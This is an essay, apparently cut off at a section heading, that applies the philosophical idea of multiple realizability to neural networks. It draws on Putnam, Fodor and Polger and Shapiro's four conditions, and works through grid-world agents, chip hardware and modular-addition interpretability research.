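# Can two neural networks share a goal but implement it differently? Multiple realizability and the universality of learned features

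## Goals, roles and realizers

Multiple realizability is the thesis, in the philosophy of mind, that different kinds of physical mechanism can underlie the same kind of mental state. Pain is the usual example. If a human, an octopus and a future robot could all be in pain, then pain can hardly be the same thing as one particular process in the human brain. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument in 1967, and philosophers have disputed its premises and conclusion ever since. A similar question arises about artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems. People describe these systems as having goals, and two networks can behave alike while working differently inside.

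Suppose two agents move around a small grid of squares in *Empty*, one of the Farama Foundation's MiniGrid test environments for learning agents. The room has no obstacles, and an agent earns a reward only when it reaches a green square, minus a small penalty for the steps it took. The first agent works out a complete path and then walks it. The second estimates at every step how far each neighbouring square is from the green one and moves to the closest, without ever building a path. If the estimates are accurate, both agents take equally short routes, and someone who saw only their moves could hardly tell them apart. Do they have the same goal?

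### What makes a state a goal

Here, a goal is a state of an agent that, combined with information about the surroundings, selects whatever actions bring about a certain outcome. An agent with the goal of reaching a green square goes around a new wall, and if someone moves the square to another corner, the agent changes its route and still ends up at the square. A marble in a sloping groove also reliably ends up at the bottom, but it has no such goal, since a finger laid across the groove stops it for good.

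An agent can perform perfectly before this test and still fail it. An agent that has learned only to go right until it hits a wall and then down does as well as the other two as long as the green square is in the bottom right corner. If the square is moved, the agent still walks to the old corner. It either has no goal or has the goal of reaching that corner, and its behavior before the move could not have shown whether its goal was to reach the square.

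Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this sort on a language model (a network trained to continue text) that received the grid as text and chose one move at a time. They rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the destination, and found no statistically significant change in any of their measures of performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and then reached its destination in all 100 runs. This behaviour meets the behavioural part of the definition of a goal, but the definition also requires a state that does the selecting, and moves on a grid are only indirect evidence of such a state.

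The clause about information is needed because a goal alone produces no particular action. Behaviourist philosophers of the mid-twentieth century ran into this problem when they tried to equate each mental state with a disposition to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of a man who believes that it will rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. His belief would lead him to take an umbrella only if he also wanted to stay dry. Similarly, the goal of reaching the green square leads an agent to step left only if the agent also represents the square as lying to the left. An agent with the same goal but a false map will walk to the wrong place.

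Some definitions leave the inside of the agent out altogether. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), a goal consists of a set of goal-states, drawn from the joint states of agent and environment, and a condition on when the agent must reach them. The symbol ◊ stands for "eventually", so that reaching the green square comes out as

φ = ◊([S = s_green])

which reads: at some future time, the state of the environment is the one with the agent on the green square. Chains of such formulas express errands with several stages, such as key, then door, then square. This fixes the outcome exactly, which is useful. But φ is something a person could set for an agent, or test an agent on, and an agent could satisfy it by luck. The role-based definition takes the outcome from a formula like φ and adds that something in the agent brings the outcome about.

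*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that accounts that look for goals in an agent's mechanism face "demarcation problems" too. The worry has some force. If the green square is the only coloured square and also ends the episode, an agent that always reaches it could be pursuing any of these three outcomes. Testing the agent in more rooms, such as one with a blue square added, can rule out some candidates but never all but one. Comparing two agents doesn't require settling on a single true goal, though. A researcher can choose one outcome, put both agents through the same changes of surroundings, and ask what inside each agent produces that outcome. The choice may be partly the researcher's, but it is the same for both agents.

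### Types, tokens, roles

The question of whether the two agents have "the same goal" is ambiguous, because "same" can mean the same token or the same type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the distinction with the string 1 1 2, which contains three numeral tokens but only two numeral types. Nobody disputes that there are two goal tokens, since each agent has its own goal-state. The open question is whether they belong to one type, like the two 1s, or to two types, like a 1 and the 2.

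We can sort tokens into types by functional role, the pattern of causes and effects that identifies a state regardless of what it is made of. A mousetrap, for example, is anything that takes in a live mouse and yields a caught one. Its realizer is the mechanism that fills this role, such as a spring, glue or a cage. Functionalism is the view that functional roles define mental states too. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire to be rid of the state. Its realizer might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres, in humans and something in silicon in a Martian.

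David Lewis turned this idea into a recipe, using a technique of the logician Frank Ramsey. Write down the generalisations about pain, replace every mental word with a variable, and assert that there are states which fit:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z and w, and x tends to cause wincing or moaning)

No mental word is left in the sentence, and no word for any kind of tissue either. A creature is in pain if it is in a state that can stand in for x. One can do the same for the goal of the two agents:

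∃g ∃m (the layout of the room tends to cause m, and g together with m tends to cause whichever moves lead to the green square)

Both agents satisfy this sentence. In the first, g is whatever marks the endpoint for path-finding, and in the second, it is whatever point the distance estimates are measured from. Because the sentence doesn't mention paths or distances, it can't distinguish the two agents, and a functionalist would add that it shouldn't.

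### Putnam's argument

Putnam was arguing against the identity theory, which U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart developed in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* describes it as the view that experiences are identical to brain processes, rather than merely accompanying them. Place compared this to lightning, which is an electric discharge. The word "lightning" does not mean "electric discharge", and people could recognise lightning for millennia before physicists discovered what it was. Identity theorists expected neuroscience to make the same sort of discovery about sensations.

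Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, the reprint of his 1967 paper, had no quarrel with the logic of this. He agreed that pain could turn out to be a brain state even though the two concepts differ, just as temperature turned out to be the mean kinetic energy of molecules. His objection was that it would almost certainly not turn out so. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Creatures of very different build share a kind of mental state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, and all get hungry.
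2. The physical states that go with pain or hunger differ in kind from one of these creatures to another.
3. Identity is one-to-one. If hunger is a certain physical kind, then everything hungry is in that physical state, and everything in that physical state is hungry.
4. Therefore hunger is not a physical kind.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the third premise is the least controversial. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing could have one without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* applies the same standard to Alexander, whose pains go with the firing of c-fibres, and Madeleine, whose pains go with the firing of a different kind, q-fibres. Since Madeleine is in pain without c-fibres firing, and Alexander without q-fibres firing, pain cannot be identical to the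 firing of either kind. On this reasoning, it is enough that Madeleine could exist, because an identity has to hold in every possible case.

The second premise is the argument's main empirical claim, and Putnam defended it by setting out what his opponents had to find. For pain, they needed a physical-chemical state that could occur in the brain of a mammal, a reptile and a mollusc, that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain, and that would also occur in any extraterrestrial capable of it. They needed such a state for every other psychological kind too, so a single counterexample would refute the theory. Putnam suggested hunger, and thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that a counterexample could be found. The identity theorist could reply that "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" is itself a single physical state, but Putnam thought this too ad hoc to take seriously.

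Putnam did make one concession that matters a good deal for neural networks. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet he described their structures as virtually identical. He allowed that parallel evolution might likewise always produce the same physical correlate of pain, but he called this an ambitious hypothesis and did not pursue it.

His own proposal was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled organisms on a generalised Turing machine, an idealised computer completely specified by a table that gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of internal state and input. The table identifies internal states only by their relations to one another and to inputs and outputs, so one can know the whole table without knowing what the states are physically. He suggested that to have pains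 at all, an organism's table would have to include something like a preference function. He also gave a reason, apart from octopuses, to expect psychology to classify states by their function. We call an animal thirsty because it heads for water and stops when it has drunk enough. Similar behaviour in two systems is some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Inferring that the same machinery produced two networks' outputs because those outputs match relies on the weaker inference.

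Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science above physics. A law of economics can cover all monetary exchanges, though some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque, and their physical descriptions have nothing interesting in common. Each exchange is a physical event, as token physicalism holds, but "monetary exchange" does not correspond to any kind in physics. Fodor concluded that economics need not reduce to physics, nor psychology to neurology.

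If a kind of state could have different realizers, it can't be identical to any one of them. But scientists need actual cases to judge whether to expect one mechanism or several. A standard candidate, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have proposed four conditions for telling genuine multiple realization from mere variation, and they doubt that many of the famous examples meet them.

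### What counts as a realizer in a network

A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of fixed numbers and applies a simple function to the results. Training sets these fixed numbers, which are called weights. The intermediate lists are called activations, and they change with every input. If such a network has a goal, at least four things might qualify as the goal's realizer: the chip it runs on, the weights, the circuits inside the network, or the algorithm it carries out.

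The chip is a poor choice of realizer. Copying the weights from one make of chip to another leaves the outputs the same, apart from rounding. If chips counted as realizers, a network's goal would gain a new one every time the network moved to a different make. One program can run on different hardware, but that doesn't help explain how the two agents in the grid differ.

The raw weights are too fine a measure, for a reason that takes a line of algebra. Let a layer compute y = B σ(Ax), where x is the input, A and B are tables of weights, and σ applies the same function to each number in a list separately. Now let P be a table that merely shuffles the order of a list. Because σ treats each number separately, σ(PAx) = P σ(Ax), and because Pᵀ undoes the shuffle,

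(BPᵀ) σ(PAx) = B σ(Ax) = y.

The network with weights PA and BPᵀ therefore gives the same output as the original on every input, by the same calculation with the intermediate numbers in a different order. Ten intermediate numbers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Counting each ordering as a different realizer would make multiple realization trivially true of every network.

The algorithm, by contrast, is too abstract. It describes a calculation that physical systems realize. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the electrons moving through a pocket calculator realize an algorithm for arithmetic. Two networks could follow the same algorithm and still divide the work among their parts quite differently.

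That leaves the weights and activations as organised into features and circuits, which is what "realizer" will mean for a network from here on. This level of description ignores the order in which neurons are listed and the chip the network runs on, but it still distinguishes a network that plans paths from one that compares distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes that a state that realizes some role can itself be a functional state relative to a still lower level of description. Likewise, a circuit realizes a goal, but it is also a role that different sets of weights can fill. The number of realizers a goal has therefore depends on the level at which one counts them.

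### The vocabulary of network internals

A *feature* is a property of the input or the situation that a network represents, such as the text so far being in French. Networks often represent a feature as a *direction*, a vector in the space of possible activations along which the property varies. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction for French, then the product v·h is a number that rises as the text becomes more recognisably French. Arghal and colleagues cite an example in which researchers trained a network only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and later found that they could read the state of the board from its activations with a linear method of this kind.

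A *circuit* is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In an image-recognition network, for example, components that respond to wheels and others that respond to windows might feed into one that responds to cars. These components and their connections would form a car-detecting circuit.

Finding a direction that tracks French shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers carry out an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and observe the effect on the output. For example, they might replace h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change, while the network is reading an English sentence, and check whether it continues in French. A functional role is a pattern of causes and effects, so evidence that a mechanism fills the role has to include causal evidence of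 this kind.

Before training starts, a network's weights are random numbers. The *random seed* is the number that determines them and, often, the order of the training data. Training the same design on the same data with two different seeds produces two networks with different weights. A *fine-tune* is a model made by further training an existing base model, as when a company trains a general language model on its own customer-service transcripts. Two fine-tunes of one base model inherit most of their internal mechanisms from it, so similarities between them are weak evidence of what training from scratch would produce, while similarities between networks trained from different seeds are stronger evidence.

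*Universality* is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. For example, image networks trained from different random seeds might all develop edge detectors. This is Putnam's ambitious hypothesis about parallel evolution applied to neural networks, where we can repeat the training and inspect every unit. If universality held without exception, networks trained to the same behaviour would share their realizers, and goals with several realizers would be possible in principle but never occur in practice. If universality often fails, cases like the two agents in the grid are common.

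The two agents' states can be classified by role or by realizer. *Typing by role* counts two states as the same kind if they play the same role, so the agents share one goal, realized in two ways. *Typing by realizer* counts two states as the same kind only if they have the same mechanism, so the agents have two goals that happen to have the same outcome. Functionalists disagree about which to use. Role functionalists take pain to be the property of being in some state that plays the pain role, while realizer functionalists take it to be whatever state plays that role in a given kind of creature. The realizer view is close to those of David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim, who tied each identity between a mental state and its realizer to a particular kind of creature or structure. The choice of typing determines what a researcher who has located the goal inside one agent may assume about the other.

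## Watches, eyes and rewired ferrets: a test for multiple realization

Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, use the example of two crows to separate multiple realization from mere variation. One crow may have a few more feathers in its wings than the other, but nobody would say that the two realize wings in different ways. If any physical difference were enough, typing by role and typing by realizer would disagree about every pair of agents, even two copies of one robot with a scratch on one of them. Anyone who claims that two agents realize the same goal differently therefore needs a way to tell which differences count.

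### The four conditions

Putnam and Fodor used multiple realization to argue against identifying mental kinds with brain kinds. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), therefore require that the samenesses and differences in a claim of multiple realization pose at least an apparent problem for the identity theory. A difference in brain weight doesn't qualify, because identity theorists readily accept that some brains weigh more than others.

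The conditions refer to taxonomies, the systems of kinds into which a science or a model sorts its subject matter. One taxonomy, S1, contains the kind that supposedly has several realizers, as psychology's classification of mental states contains hunger. The other, S2, sorts the candidate realizers, as neuroscience sorts brain states. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

1. Sameness: As and Bs belong to the same kind in S1.
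2. Difference: As and Bs belong to different kinds in S2.
3. Relevance: the factors that make As and Bs different kinds in S2 are among those that make them one kind in S1.
4. Distinctness: the relevant S2 variation between As and Bs is distinct from the variation within the S1 kind (the intra-kind variation).

Sameness and difference restate the basic idea that one kind can have two sorts of realizer. Polger and Shapiro tie both to taxonomies because earlier disputes relied on common-sense notions of "same" and "different", and the two sides often talked past each other. Baysan's *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book* illustrates the problem with the question of whether fish swim. They do if swimming is moving one's body through water, but perhaps not if it is exactly what people do in a pool. If a science already needs a kind for its explanations, its taxonomy gives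 an answer that neither side invented for the dispute.

The relevance condition requires that the factors that make two things different also make them members of the same kind. The favourite example in *The Multiple Realization Book*, according to Levin's (2016) review, is the corkscrew. A corkscrew removes a cork by twisting a screw into it and then applying opposing forces to cork and bottle. A waiter's corkscrew does this with one hinged lever, and another common design does it with two. The levers make the designs different, and they are also how each tool works as a corkscrew. The colour of the handle has nothing to do with pulling corks, so two corkscrews that differ only in colour are alike in every way that matters to the kind.

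The distinctness condition excludes differences that are relevant but slight. A handle's length affects its leverage, so a difference in length passes the relevance condition. But two waiter's corkscrews whose handles differ by a millimetre are two individuals of one design. Without the distinctness condition, nearly every corkscrew would count as a new realizer of its kind.

### Watches

In her review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Godman found its watch example the most helpful. A mechanical watch stores energy in a wound spring, and a toothed mechanism called an escapement releases it in even steps. A quartz watch stores energy chemically in a battery and controls the movement with the oscillations of a quartz crystal.

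A mechanical watch and a battery-powered watch both tell the time, so classifying devices by purpose puts them in one kind. Watchmakers who sort by mechanism put them in two. The watches differ in their source of energy and in how they control its release. These same features make each one a timekeeper, so the difference is relevant. It is also distinct from the ways watches ordinarily vary, since a mechanical watch that runs fast or slow is no closer to having a battery. The two watches therefore meet all four conditions.

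A red watch and a blue one may have the same mechanism. Colour contributes nothing to telling the time, so this difference fails the relevance condition. (Godman treats it as a failure of distinctness, but Polger and Shapiro's discussion of coloured corkscrew handles treats it as a failure of relevance.) A slow watch differs from an accurate one in the rate at which its hands move, which is highly relevant to telling the time. But watches of a single make vary in their rate, and a watch that loses two minutes a day is a poorer specimen of the same thing, so this difference fails the distinctness condition.

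### Eyes, ferrets and opsins

Polger and Shapiro accept at least one natural case of multiple realization. A mammal's camera eye uses a single lens to focus an image on a retina, while an insect's compound eye has many small units that each sample a narrow part of the scene. Both eyes gather information from light, but they do it differently, and no amount of ordinary variation among camera eyes would produce a compound eye.

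The verdict depends on which difference is being considered, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same two philosophers wrote in 2012 that camera and compound eyes with different light-sensitive chemicals were not a genuine case of multiple realization. Such eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but a finer description shows that they do different things, because they respond to different ranges of light. One way to reconcile the two verdicts is to say that the chemicals change what an eye responds to, while the different optics achieve the same result in two ways. On this reading, the test applies to a specific difference between two things, so the same pair can pass on one difference and fail on another.

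Octopus and primate eyes, which Putnam had described as virtually identical in structure, do not have exactly the same function. Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that they have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they also respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Their functions are similar, but the argument against the identity theory requires the functional kind to be identical.

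The best-known candidate from neuroscience is an experiment on ferrets. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the retina in developing ferrets to the part of the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that normally handles sound. Signals from the eyes then reached the auditory cortex, and the animals could see, to some extent, with tissue that serves hearing in other ferrets. This looks like what Putnam needed, one mental capacity in two different pieces of brain.

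Polger and Shapiro think the ferret case fails the test. The rewired ferrets were worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart. As Levin reports their argument, the animals' sight was close to normal to the degree that cells in the auditory cortex had rearranged themselves into the pattern of a visual cortex. The function was therefore the same only where the mechanism had become similar. The relevance condition requires a difference in mechanism that contributes to the sameness of sight, and the ferrets provide none. The small differences that remain are like those among ordinary ferrets, so the case fails the distinctness condition too.

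The last example is colour vision. People with normal colour vision have three types of cone cell, each with its own light-absorbing protein, or opsin, and the exact opsins vary from person to person. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett count these variants as different realizers of normal colour vision. Polger and Shapiro reply that the opsin differences are just individual differences among people with normal colour vision, which makes them a biological version of the slow watch. Levin agrees that Aizawa and Gillett make multiple realization too easy to achieve.

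### Objections to the test

Aizawa questioned the logic of Polger and Shapiro's four conditions. Their summary of the book introduces the conditions with an "if", which makes them sufficient, so anything that meets all four is a case of multiple realization. But rejecting the opsins for failing one requires each condition to be necessary, and the book does call them jointly necessary. Shapiro answered that he considered the four jointly sufficient and would also call each one necessary, though Polger might not be so bold. The two then agreed that the conditions are "necessary and sufficient" for being evidence of multiple realization as they currently understand it, and kept the right to add more later. The answer is slightly untidy, but it allows them to use the test both to accept the watches and to reject the ferrets.

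Aizawa also asked whether A and B stand for kinds or for individual things. The reply was that taxonomies sort individuals, and that by sorting them we learn which of their differences are differences of kind. In practice, then, a claim about two kinds of realizer requires some knowledge of how individuals within each kind vary. Someone unfamiliar with watches who saw only one mechanical and one quartz watch could not tell whether the battery was part of a general design or a quirk of that one watch.

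Besides appealing to relevance and distinctness, Polger and Shapiro claim that the rewired ferrets fail the sameness condition, because animals with the same visual capacity should perform identically on visual tasks. Godman finds this far too strict. People differ in working memory, yet psychologists study it as a single kind, and quantitative psychology would not get far without such variation. She seems right, and the verdict on the ferrets holds without this claim, as she accepts. But the test then needs another way to determine how much difference in performance is compatible with sameness.

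Aizawa's more serious objection is to the choice of example. Ferrets never faced selection pressure to cope with surgically rerouted optic fibres, so it is no surprise that they recovered badly. But every organism has to hold many functions steady while its parts change. The vestibulo-ocular reflex, for example, moves the eyes to compensate for head movements, which keeps the image on the retina still. As a child's head grows, the reflex has to adapt to keep working. Aizawa argues that one should look for multiple realization in cases like this, where there is pressure to keep the outcome constant.

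He calls the general pattern "compensatory differences", meaning that a change in one property of the realizer makes up for a change in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an answer to a dilemma that Shapiro posed in 2000. If two supposed realizers share the properties that matter causally, Shapiro said, they are not different realizers. If they don't, they have so little in common that only dull generalisations cover both, such as that all mousetraps catch mice. With compensation, realizers could differ in properties that matter and still produce exactly the same result.

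Polger and Shapiro reply that multiple realization was meant to block reduction. They doubt that anyone ever thought this kind of variation did so, and if it doesn't, it isn't multiple realization in the sense that Putnam and Fodor needed. Mazviita Chirimuuta instead questions the test. The distinctness condition would probably exclude many cases in which an organism maintains a function despite changes in its lower-level mechanisms, and she suspects that a test with this result misses something about how living systems are organised.

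Neural networks provide an exact example of compensation. Take a layer that computes y = B σ(Ax), and let σ replace every negative number with zero, as it does in many networks. If we double every weight in A and halve every weight in B, the output is

(½B) σ(2Ax) = (½B) · 2σ(Ax) = B σ(Ax) = y.

Every nonzero weight is now different. Either change alone would have altered the output, but together they leave it the same on every input. It would be unreasonable to say that the network now computes y in a different way. So compensation isn't enough for multiple realization, which supports Polger and Shapiro. But compensation doesn't rule out multiple realization, because a network can compensate by acquiring a new mechanism. If researchers disabled a circuit and further training led other components to do its job by a different calculation, the new mechanism could meet all four conditions.

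Chirimuuta also complains that the test is developed using toy examples like the corkscrew, with real science brought in mainly to debunk. Godman similarly worries that a test that fits artefacts neatly but finds few cases in nature may be a poor test for nature. Neural networks fall awkwardly between artefacts and nature. Engineers choose the number of layers, but training produces the circuits, and no blueprint shows what kind of circuit a network has.

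Baysan objects that Polger and Shapiro argue from the scarcity of actual multiple realization, when many philosophers care about whether it is possible. In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro reply that claims about possibility need evidence too, and that the burden of proof is heavier without actual cases. This dispute matters less for networks than for minds, because a programmer could write one grid agent that plans paths and another that compares distances, so both mechanisms are clearly possible. The open question is which of them training produces, and how often.

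### Levels of detail

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that defenders of multiple realization describe mental kinds and physical kinds at different levels of detail, or "grains". The defenders describe hunger loosely enough to cover both a person and an octopus, but they describe the two brains so closely that any difference in the tissue makes a different kind. Anyone who mismatches the grains this way will find multiple realization in every case they examine.

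The remedy is to describe mental states and brains at the same grain. At a coarse grain, a person and an octopus might share both hunger and some broad type of neural process. At a fine grain, their brains differ, but so does their hunger, which has different triggers and leads to different behaviour. Bechtel and Mundale claimed that mental and neural kinds correspond once the grain is the same. As support, they pointed to neuroscience, where researchers study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision. They argued that this works only because the two species share mechanisms.

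Critics have attacked the evidence more successfully than the point about grain. Aizawa denied that comparing the brains of two species presupposes that they work the same way. Shapiro, though sceptical of multiple realization himself, noted that Bechtel and Mundale had compared only homologous brain structures, which one would expect to be similar because species inherit them from a common ancestor. A fair search would look at different brains that produce similar vision. The same caution applies to comparing fine-tunes of one base model, since they also share an origin.

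In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf (2020) compares early vision across species and argues that different physical mechanisms converge on common functional properties at more than one level. He also argues that finding these properties doesn't require an artificially coarse description of the function. Another reply, *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, revises Polger and Shapiro's recipe and concludes that multiple realization in living things is more common than they suggest. If these papers are right, the grain problem calls for care but doesn't refute multiple realization in general.

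The error Bechtel and Mundale identified is easy to make with networks. "Reaches the green square" is a very coarse description of behaviour, and a table of weights is a very fine description of mechanism, so someone who pairs them will conclude that every trained agent realizes the goal in its own way. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and describe behaviour too finely. If the two grid agents have only a few milliseconds before their first move, the agent that plans a whole path may run out of time, while the agent that compares neighbouring squares does not. A sufficiently fine description of behaviour can distinguish almost any two mechanisms in this way, which would leave almost no function with more than one. Anyone who claims that two networks realize one goal differently therefore has to state the range of conditions over which they share the goal and the level at which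 their mechanisms differ.

### Does being a computation guarantee multiple realizability?

In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro argue that minds need not be multiply realizable just because the same program, such as a web browser, can run on different makes of computer. They suspect that this comparison with programs is one important reason why philosophers find multiple realization so obvious. The same comparison could make all this care seem unnecessary for networks, since a network is a program.

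They first ask whether thinking is literally computing or only resembles it. We can describe digestion as a function with undigested food as input and digested food as output, but that's a poor reason to call the stomach a computer. Computational models of the brain might likewise describe what the brain achieves but not how.

Even if brains do compute, we still need to ask what it means to call a computation "abstract". A Turing machine, as a mathematical object, has an unlimited tape, which no physical thing has. If computations are objects of this sort, they can't be identical to physical states, but that is because they are mathematical, not because they are multiply realized. A physical computer is abstract only in the sense that we can describe it without most of its details. Leaving out details doesn't change the thing described. If water is H₂O, for example, calling it "the stuff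 that fills the oceans" doesn't give it more realizers.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives a more careful argument for multiple realizability, based on the claim that computation is medium-independent. He means that the rules of a computation depend only on certain differences in what it processes, such as the rate at which a neuron fires, and not on the material. Polger and Shapiro find two definitions of medium independence in his work. One defines it in terms of multiple realizability, so the argument assumes its conclusion. The other says that a process depends on some physical properties and not on others, which is true of any causal process. A ball's speed down a slope doesn't depend on its colour, and nobody infers anything about multiple realization from that. The things a computation processes must also be physically alike in the respects its rules depend on, and how many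 kinds of material can meet this requirement varies with the computation.

They find a similar confusion in Fodor's example of monetary exchange. Fodor illustrated his point with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, which he took to hold whatever money is made of. But the law depends on the physical condition of the coins, because people spend the worn or clipped ones and keep those of the same face value that contain more metal.

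This shows that we have to check whether a computational process is multiply realizable. It doesn't show that none are, and Polger and Shapiro don't claim that it does. Their doubt about stomachs and brains doesn't apply to a neural network, which is literally a program that a computer runs, but the point about description still does. Saying that two agents both head for the green square leaves out how they do it, and leaving that out doesn't mean there are two mechanisms. Even if we grant that any program can run on many machines, it follows only that one agent's mechanism could run on another chip, not that a second agent with the same goal has a different mechanism.

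### The same weights on two kinds of chip

Suppose a company runs the path-planning agent on a graphics processor and a copy with the same weights on a tensor processing unit, a Google chip whose circuits for multiplying tables of numbers are arranged differently. Does the agent's goal have two realizers?

The sameness condition holds. The two chips may add a long column of numbers in different orders, and because computers round each partial sum, the totals can differ in the last digits. This could occasionally change a close choice between two moves, but such slips are like the second or two a good watch loses in a day. The difference condition also holds if S2 is a chip engineer's taxonomy.

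Whether the chips meet the relevance condition depends on the kind in question. If the kind is "device that multiplies tables of numbers", they resemble the two watches. Each chip computes the product in its own way, and that way of computing is what makes it a multiplier, so there is a good case that multiplication has two realizers here. If the kind is "agent with the goal of reaching the green square", the chips are more like steel and aluminium in a corkscrew, which Shapiro judged identical as far as removing corks goes. The agent needs only the right products from a chip, and both chips supply them.

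A defender of multiple realization could object that this makes it too easy for two systems to count as the same. Levin raises this worry about Polger and Shapiro's remarks on machine minds. She writes that if silicon circuitry can count as relevantly similar to a brain, the standard of similarity is so liberal that the case starts to look like multiple realization after all. The same could be said of the chips, since calling them alike because they return the same products classifies them by role. The objection is serious for someone who wants to know whether a mind needs neurons, because the material is what is in dispute.

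Running the same weights on two kinds of chip does not count as multiple realization of a goal. A network's features and circuits realize its goal, and these are the same on both chips. The difference condition therefore fails at this level, so the question of relevance does not arise.

### Applying the test to networks

Applied to networks, S1 sorts them by goal or function, and S2 sorts them by mechanism. Two networks count as having the same goal if they bring about the same outcome across a stated range of changes to their environment. The agent that only goes right and then down showed that matching scores in the training environment are not enough. Two networks count as having different mechanisms if they use different features or circuits. Reordering a network's neurons, rescaling its weights or running it on a different chip does not count as changing its mechanism.

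S2 is the weaker of the two taxonomies. Danny Booth and Couch criticised Polger and Shapiro for relying on scientists to supply the kinds, when scientists often disagree about them. Polger and Shapiro answered that a taxonomy, like any other evidence, is fallible evidence about real distinctions. The problem is worse for networks because researchers have no settled list of circuit kinds. The relevance condition helps a little, because researchers can test it directly with interventions. If they disable the part in which two networks differ and both still reach the square, the difference is irrelevant to reaching it, as a watch's colour is to keeping time.

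They should also check for the ferret pattern. If one group of networks has an unusual mechanism and performs worse the more unusual that mechanism is, then the difference in mechanism explains a difference in performance and is not evidence of two ways to do the same thing.

To apply the distinctness condition, we need to know how much networks of one kind differ from each other. We can measure this by comparing networks that share a design, training data and training procedure but have different random seeds, like watches from one production line. This measurement also fills the gap that Godman's objection left in the sameness condition. Two networks can count as sharing a function if their performance differs no more than that of two networks that differ only in seed.

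Let d(m, n) measure how far apart the mechanisms of networks m and n are, for example by how differently their outputs change when a researcher disables corresponding parts. Ten networks trained from different seeds give 45 pairwise values of d. Suppose, for illustration, that these values lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If a network with a different design or different training data is 0.25 from each of the ten, it fits the group. If it is 0.9 from each, it is a candidate for a different kind. A value of 0.9 on a badly chosen measure would mean nothing, so the measure has to track differences that passed the relevance condition.

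But different seeds might themselves lead to different mechanisms, so that half of the ten agents plan paths and half compare distances. The largest gap between seeds would then be as large as the difference being tested, and comparing sizes alone would lead us to dismiss that difference as individual variation. In 2012, Shapiro and Polger required the variation between realizers to be greater than individual differences, but in the book they required it to be distinct from them. "Distinct" is the better word for networks. If the seeds form two separate clusters, the clusters are candidate kinds, and the gap between them should be measured against the spread within each. If the seeds form a continuous range, they are one kind, however wide the range.

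Measuring how much networks vary between training runs requires training the same network several times from different random seeds. Ten runs are cheap for a small network, but few organisations could afford to train a large language model ten times just to measure the spread. Without several seeds, we can't tell whether a striking difference between two models is a difference in kind or one that any two training runs would have produced, so the distinctness condition remains undecided.

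The two agents in the grid meet the first three conditions. Both reach the green square wherever it is and whatever walls are in the way, so they share a goal over that range. They use different mechanisms, since one builds a path and the other compares distances, and each mechanism is what gets its agent to the square. With only one agent of each sort, though, we can't tell whether they meet the fourth condition.

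## Modular addition: two algorithms for one sum

Unlike the two grid agents, small networks that do clock arithmetic have been trained hundreds of times, from many random seeds and in several designs, and researchers have worked out what happens inside them in unusual detail. These networks compute a function rather than pursue a goal, but we can use them to study whether networks that give the same answers arrive at them in the same way.

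Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. A network for this task takes two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

### Why these networks can be taken apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind current language models) to add modulo 113. This task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could train on 30% of them, test on the rest, and record what every part of the network did on every input. Nobody can do this with a language model because it has too many possible inputs to list.

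The task's well-understood mathematics also helps. Modular addition is periodic, and Fourier analysis, which breaks periodic patterns into waves, showed that the network's activations were mostly combinations of a few waves. The network turned each number a into points on circles, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Of 56 possible frequencies, the network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

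Nanda and colleagues then intervened on the network to check that it used these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas they had worked out, accuracy did not change.

### Adding angles or averaging points

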